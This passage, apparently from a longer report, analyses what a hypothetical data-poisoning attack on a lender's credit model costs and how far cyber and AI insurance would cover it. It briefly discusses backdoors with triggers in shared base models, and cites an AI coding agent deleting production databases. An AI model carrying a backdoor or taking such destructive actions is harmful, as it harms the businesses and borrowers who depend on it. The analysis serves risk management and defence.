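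The lender may have no right to cancel those loans, and many of the borrowers probably did nothing wrong. It can at least contact the ones who seem likely to struggle, before they miss a payment. If its lending budget was fixed, some of the roughly 45,900 other applicants it refused lost out to the broker's clients, but no review can identify exactly which ones.

The lender should also mark all 2,328 approvals in its records so that nobody uses them as training examples without checking them first. If the lender trained its next model to reproduce past decisions, these approvals would bias that model towards the same broker, and there are more than ten times as many of them as there were examples from the contractor.

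## Counting the loss and insuring against it

Once the hypothetical lender has a sound model again, it can add up what the 200 false files cost. The largest loss is from bad loans, which data breaches rarely cause and ordinary cyber insurance may not cover.

### What an integrity loss costs

A data breach and a model integrity compromise share some types of cost, but the largest costs usually differ. The amounts for the lender are based on invented inputs.

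| Cost | After a data breach | After a model integrity compromise | Invented lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Finding the way in and the data exposed | Finding what changed, when and how | $300,000 |
| Repair | Closing the gap and restoring data | Retraining and validating the model | $120,000 |
| Interruption | Income lost while systems are down | Staff doing the model's work | $600,000 |
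| Notification and credit monitoring | Often large | None, unless the event is also a breach | $0 |
| Wrong decisions | Rare | The loss on each one | $1,555,200 |
| Re-examination | Little or none | Reviewing the model's past decisions | $349,200 |
| Liability | Claims by people whose data leaked | Claims by people harmed by the decisions | Not estimated |
| Total | | | $2,924,400 |

If each of the 864 excess loans was for $9,000 and the lender loses 20% of the money, the loss is:

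864 × $9,000 × 0.20 = $1,555,200

Re-examining all 2,328 of the broker's approvals at $150 each costs $349,200. The $150 is much more than the cost of half an hour of staff time because the lender also has to buy new credit reports and reconstruct applications whose text it no longer has. The $600,000 pays staff $50 an hour to decide 800 applications a day for 30 days, at half an hour each. The computing for retraining costs only about $120, so nearly all of the $120,000 pays people to check loan files, test the new model and approve it for use.

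The loan losses are a forecast, because few of the bad loans will have defaulted by day 150. The total would be about $2.15 million if the lender eventually loses 10% of the money instead of 20%, and about $3.70 million if it loses 30%. An accountant might also subtract the interest on any of the 864 loans that borrowers repay, since the lender would not have made those loans with an unbiased model.

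The interruption cost depends on how the lender responds. The bias costs it about $10,400 a day in future loan losses, while having staff decide every application costs $20,000 a day. Having staff decide only the broker's 16 daily applications costs about $400 a day and stops the known loss. A lender that switched to this after five days would spend about $110,000 on manual work over 30 days, compared with $600,000 if staff decided every application throughout. It would first have to check that no other broker's name has a similar effect, but an insurer could reasonably question whether that check needed a month.

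The total leaves out liability because nobody knows who will sue. Borrowers might complain that the lender gave them loans they could not afford. Applicants who lost out to the broker's clients might also have a case, but the lender can't identify them, and they probably don't know what happened.

### What a cyber policy covers

A cyber policy typically pays for listed costs that result from listed events, known as triggers. A specimen policy for British businesses from Tokio Marine HCC (2026) lists 15 types of first-party loss, meaning loss to the policyholder itself. They include notification, credit monitoring, extortion payments and data recovery, but not the cost of a wrong decision. The list therefore leaves out the lender's loan losses and probably its re-examination costs, which together make up 65% of the total.

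The closest item is transfer fraud, in which a deception leads the policyholder to send money "to an unintended recipient". The lender meant to pay each borrower, so this probably doesn't apply. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum from the risk-modelling company CyberCube, warns more generally that a company whose AI harms only the company itself may have no cover, while one whose AI harms its customers may be able to claim on several kinds of liability insurance.

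The other $1,020,000, for investigation, retraining and manual work, is closer to the listed costs, but the lender could still fail to recover it for several reasons.

### No unauthorised access

The Tokio Marine HCC policy covers forensic costs only if there is a security or privacy breach. The main form of security breach is "unauthorised access to, or unauthorised use of, an Insured Computer System". The hypothetical contractor had permission to deliver loan files. The lender could argue that delivering false ones was unauthorised use, but the insurer could answer that the contractor used the system as agreed and lied about the files' contents. The definition also includes infection by malicious code, but a false loan file is not malicious code.

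If an intruder had broken in and edited the weights to produce the same bias, the incident would clearly have been a security breach. The definition might even apply if an outsider had planted the files on the contractor's computers, because for these costs it extends to some suppliers' systems. Two lenders with identical losses could therefore get different coverage decisions from the same insurer.

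Cover for data recovery and business interruption has a different trigger, a system failure, which the policy defines as an "unplanned outage, interruption, failure, suspension or degradation of service". The causes the policy lists are only examples, so the failure need not involve an intruder. But the lender's model answered every application for 150 days, so the lender would have to persuade the insurer that a service has degraded when it runs on time but gives wrong answers. That reading is reasonable, though the wording fits an outage much better.

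Other insurers' wording can be narrower. Beazley covers data recovery costs only when they are a "direct result" of a security breach. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes a similar coverage problem at PocketOS Software, where an AI coding agent accidentally deleted the production databases. Because the agent used valid credentials and there was no attacker, the loss possibly did not trigger coverage.

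### Restoring data and improving a model

The Tokio Marine HCC policy pays to restore data and programs "to the same state and with the same contents" as just before the damage. This works well for a company with a backup. If an intruder ruined a good model and no copy survived, retraining might count as recreating it, since the policy covers "machine time". But the hypothetical lender's model favoured the broker from its first day in service, so it has no earlier good state to restore.

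The order of events is also a problem. The policy covers data that a system failure has damaged, but the lender's false data came first and caused the failure, if there was one. For data bought from someone else, the policy pays no more than the purchase price, so the lender could recover at most what it paid for the contractor's files.

Insurers often exclude betterment, which is any improvement over the state before the loss. Tokio Marine HCC's business interruption cover excludes restoring data "to a level beyond that which existed prior to the System Failure". It also excludes the cost of finding and fixing programming errors. A retrained model that treats all brokers alike is better than any version the lender has used, so an insurer could call the whole retraining bill betterment.

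Some insurers sell betterment cover as an extra. The *Cyber Insurance Policy* (2025) of Sidlesham Parish Council in England lists "Betterment Costs" as "Not Insured".

### The date of discovery

A policy can still cover a compromise that is discovered late. Tokio Marine HCC covers first-party events that an executive first discovers during the policy period, even if they began earlier. This applies only if no executive knew or should have known about the problem before a date fixed in the policy. An executive must then notify the insurer within 60 days. If an analyst had noticed the broker's approval rate on day 90 and told nobody senior, the 60-day period would not have started.

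Hiscox's *Cyber Coverage Part* (2019) also requires that the event first occurred on or after a retroactive date. The lender would then have to decide whether the event occurred when the false files arrived, when it trained the model or when the model entered service. In a sample policy from Chubb, data recovery cover depends on when senior staff discovered the incident, while cover for losses caused by an interruption elsewhere depends on when the incident first occurred.

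Business interruption cover can run out before anyone knows there is a problem. Under the Tokio Marine HCC policy, the period for which the insurer pays starts when the system failure starts, not when someone discovers it, and each policy sets a maximum length. If the hypothetical lender's maximum were 120 days, the period would have ended a month before day 150, and none of the 30 days of manual work would be covered.

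Even within that period, the insurer pays for extra staff only up to the covered income loss they prevent. The lender would need to show how much profit it would have lost if it had stopped lending.

### Proof of cause

Tokio Marine HCC pays first-party losses only if the policyholder provides "clear evidence" that the losses resulted directly from the event that triggers cover. The lender's retraining test is good evidence that the 200 files caused the bias, but it doesn't show whether there was unauthorised access. To recover its forensic costs, the lender would also need delivery records, access logs or messages that show how the files got in.

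The lender must submit a signed proof of loss within 90 days of an executive discovering the event, unless the insurer extends the deadline. The proof must include the cause and a detailed calculation of the loss. Ninety days is enough to retrain a small model, but perhaps not to get records from an uncooperative supplier.

The policy also excludes dishonest acts by an insured person, and a contractor who works under the policyholder's supervision can count as one. The exclusion should not defeat the lender's claim, because it does not apply to an insured who took no part in the dishonesty and did not know about it beforehand. A private settlement with the contractor could be more damaging, because an insurer that pays takes over the policyholder's right to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, and the policyholder must not do anything to harm that right.

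The specimen policy excludes most liability claims by customers over professional services, so a complaint about an unaffordable loan would probably belong under professional liability insurance. According to the law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim, not on the technology involved. A rejected applicant's discrimination claim may therefore fall under a different policy from a negligence claim. Kenneally (2025), in *Artificial Insurance*, finds that conventional policies typically exclude discrimination.

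### Insurance that names data poisoning

Some insurers now advertise cover for data poisoning. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements (additions to a policy) and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations. They coded 243 (17%) as covered, 91 as excluded, more than two-thirds as having no public position and the rest as unclear.

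Eight of the 26 were found to cover data poisoning. Only two threats were covered by more, with nine each. Four covered a compromised foundation (base) model.

These numbers measure what insurers say in public, not what they pay. The researchers coded a threat as covered if a product page named it, even though the contract might be narrower. They call the result an upper bound and note that no seller has published how losses on its AI insurance products developed over time. Two of the main sellers, Armilla and AIUC, had offered such cover for less than two policy years.

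One of the eight shows how generous the coding can be. Coalition (2024), a cyber insurer unrelated to the Coalition for Secure AI, announced an endorsement that covers computer security failures caused by AI. This would help a company whose attacker used AI to break in, but the lender's AI was itself the target. Coalition's later wording may be wider, though the 2024 announcement gives little reason to think that the endorsement covers a poisoned model.

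AXA XL (2024) announced a more relevant endorsement, an addition to its cyber policy for companies that develop their own generative AI. It lists three risks: data poisoning, the use of training material without permission, and liability under the EU's AI Act. Its description of poisoning includes training data that does not belong to the client.

Neither the announcement nor the product sheet, AXA XL's *Gen AI endorsement for CyberRiskConnect*, sets out the contract terms. The sheet describes data poisoning as a type of cyber-attack and warns that cover depends on the policy. The hypothetical lender would need to know whether fine-tuning a downloaded model counts as developing one, whether a false delivery by an authorised supplier counts as a cyber-attack, and which costs the insurer pays. The announcement mentions data clean-up and litigation, which together might be a small part of the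 lender's loss.

Standalone AI policies avoid some of the trigger problems but have other gaps. According to FF News, Armilla's cover for model errors pays for third parties' financial losses, whereas the lender's bad loans are its own loss.

Munich Re's aiSure instead insures a promise that a model will perform to an agreed standard. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) reports that one version offers AI developers and vendors up to 15 million euros or dollars in cover. Munich Re's examples include a loan-decision model for credit unions, which is close to the lender's business. If a vendor had sold the lender its model with such a guarantee, the lender might only have to prove that the model had missed the standard, not that anyone had attacked it.

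A small, targeted bias may not breach a guarantee about overall performance. The 864 excess approvals are 0.72% of the model's 120,000 decisions. A guarantee that allowed 2% of decisions to be wrong would not pay for them unless the model was already making many other mistakes. The lender would need a guarantee that set limits for each broker or other subgroup, and would have to know beforehand which subgroups to list.

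Even when an insurer accepts a claim, a sublimit can cap the payment for one type of loss below the policy's overall limit. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a policy with $5 million of cyber cover but $500,000 for AI. With that sublimit, the lender would recover at most 17% of its $2,924,400 loss.

A lender renewing its insurance could ask the insurer to state in the contract that:

- corrupted training data can trigger cover without unauthorised access;
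- restoring a model includes retraining and validating it;
- the interruption period begins at discovery;
- financial losses from wrong decisions are covered, up to a stated amount.

The insurer may well refuse the last of these, because it would be taking on part of the lender's credit risk. The other three are easier to price and would extend the policy to cover most of the remaining $1,020,000.

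### The exclusions of January 2026

Some insurers have added AI cover, but others have removed it. The Insurance Services Office, a Verisk subsidiary that drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three generative AI exclusions in January 2026. The main one, whose text PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The second excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to product liability policies.

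The exclusions are optional endorsements to general liability policies (Independent Agent, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*), so they do not remove anything from a cyber policy. Their definition of generative AI is broad. In the personal and advertising injury form (Insurance Services Office, *Exclusion*, 2025), it includes any trained model with "the ability to create content or responses". The lender's fine-tuned model would probably qualify, but the lender's losses are purely financial, so general liability insurance would probably not have paid for them anyway.

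The exclusions matter more when a compromised model causes physical harm. Suppose someone poisons a generative model that controls warehouse robots, and a robot injures a visitor. A general liability policy with the new exclusion might not pay, and the Tokio Marine HCC cyber policy excludes bodily injury, so the warehouse operator could have both policies and still be uninsured for the injury.

Some exclusions go much further. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has filed an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of employee benefit plans. Leung and colleagues judged that it excludes 39 of their 55 threats. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. A lawyer quoted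 in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) said that insurers are increasingly applying to use the three standard forms.

### No known claim

There seems to be no public record of an insurer paying for a poisoned or altered model, or of a court deciding such a claim. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. Deepfakes and copyright disputes led the early losses, while companies that merely use AI, as the lender does, barely appeared.

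Insurers rarely publish individual claims, and a company that settles one privately has good reason not to disclose it, so a few payments could have gone unreported. Victims may also not know that anyone has altered their models. Still, an insurer has little evidence for setting premiums, and a policyholder can't look up how a court has interpreted terms such as "degradation of service" in a case like this.

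Insurers may not consider poisoning a leading concern. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a September report by AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM that names four AI loss scenarios: deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a defective output that harms someone else, and an outage at an AI provider. A poisoned model is not among them, even though AXA XL sells an endorsement for data poisoning.

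In *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, Chubb recommends treating AI as a "multiplier of existing insured perils" instead of a separate risk. That works for deepfake fraud, which is still fraud, but less well for the lender, because the largest part of its loss does not match any risk in an ordinary cyber policy.

### Is the risk insurable?

Insurers traditionally judge a new risk by criteria that Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. Three matter most here: whether losses happen by chance, whether they are independent of one another, and whether an insurer can estimate their size and frequency.

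An attack by an outsider counts as chance from the victim's point of view, even though the attacker planned it. The greater difficulty is that a lender with a poor loan book might blame its losses on a poisoned model. The insurer would want to see the original training data and the results of the retraining test before accepting that poisoning had caused the losses. Policyholders also know more than insurers about their own risks. A Geneva Association survey found that more than 90% of businesses thought they needed AI insurance, but interest tended to be higher among those that had already had a serious AI incident. If mostly high-risk companies buy cover, the insurer has to raise its prices, which drives away lower-risk ones.

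The lender can work out its own loss because it has a record of every decision, but an insurer also needs to know how often such events happen, and nobody does. Kenneally compared seven types of policy with 15 AI risks, relying on expert judgement because there were too few claims to analyse. In a companion study, Leung and colleagues compared the threats they examined with 3,054 public AI incidents and found little relation between how often a threat occurred and how many products claimed to cover it. Seven products claimed to cover model drift, in which a model's performance declines as the world changes, but there were no recorded incidents of it.

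An insurer can handle this uncertainty for a while by charging more and setting low limits, as long as its customers' losses are independent. Leung and colleagues put data poisoning in their most insurable group, partly because such losses are often independent between companies. That seems right for the hypothetical lender, since the 200 false files affected only its own model. But when many companies share a poisoned base model, their losses are not independent.

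### One base model, many claims

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 lenders, and each has a 1% chance per year of a loss like the one in the invented example. The average cost is about $29,000 per lender per year whether the risks are separate or shared, but the insurer's total loss in its worst year depends on which they are.

| | 1,000 unrelated models | One shared base model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of claims per year | 10 | 10 |
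| Most years | 7 to 13 claims | No claims |
| A very bad year | More than 20 claims, less than once in 500 years | 1,000 claims, once in 100 years |
| Cost of that year | $61 million for 21 claims | $2.9 billion |

When the models are separate, the insurer can collect about $29 million a year, plus a margin, and be fairly sure of paying every claim, but one event in a shared model would cost as much as 100 years of those premiums. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an executive at the insurance broker Aon likewise said that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims that all follow from one AI provider's error.

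The shared column shows the worst case. A backdoor harms a lender only if its trigger appears in that lender's applications, fine-tuning removes some backdoors, and lenders may use different versions of the model. But much of the cost doesn't depend on harmful decisions. If researchers announced a backdoor in a popular open-weight model, every lender using it might have to investigate, retrain and decide applications by hand. In the invented case, those items cost $1,020,000 per lender, so 1,000 lenders would spend about $1 billion even if none had made a bad loan.

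Laux and colleagues list the poisoning of a foundation model among the events that could affect all of a model's users at once. They point out that an insurer can often detect from outside that a company uses a particular AI service, but not what the company uses it for. An open-weight model running on a company's own servers may be even harder to detect. An insurer could therefore unknowingly have hundreds of customers who depend on the same model.

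Insurers already cover some disasters that hit many customers at once, such as hurricanes, but Leung and colleagues explain why the same methods are hard to apply to poisoned models. A hurricane has a date and a measurable strength, so an insurer can buy protection that pays when the wind reaches a certain speed. There is no agreed measure of how severe a model poisoning is, and investors in catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers after a disaster, would need one before they could price the risk.

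Leung and colleagues expect the first responses to be contractual. Companies can use more than one base model, and some AI providers already promise to cover certain copyright claims against their customers. They also expect insurers to limit or exclude cover for losses from a single provider. Shared reinsurance and government support would come later, if at all, because insurers first need enough loss data to define what counts as an event. These measures offer little to a lender that downloads a free model, since open licences usually disclaim liability.

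They also suggest that companies in the same industry could insure one another through a jointly owned insurer, which would pay routine losses and buy protection against large ones. Lenders could use such a pool to share the cost of separate attacks like the contractor's. The pool would protect them much less against a poisoned base model if most of them had built on that model.
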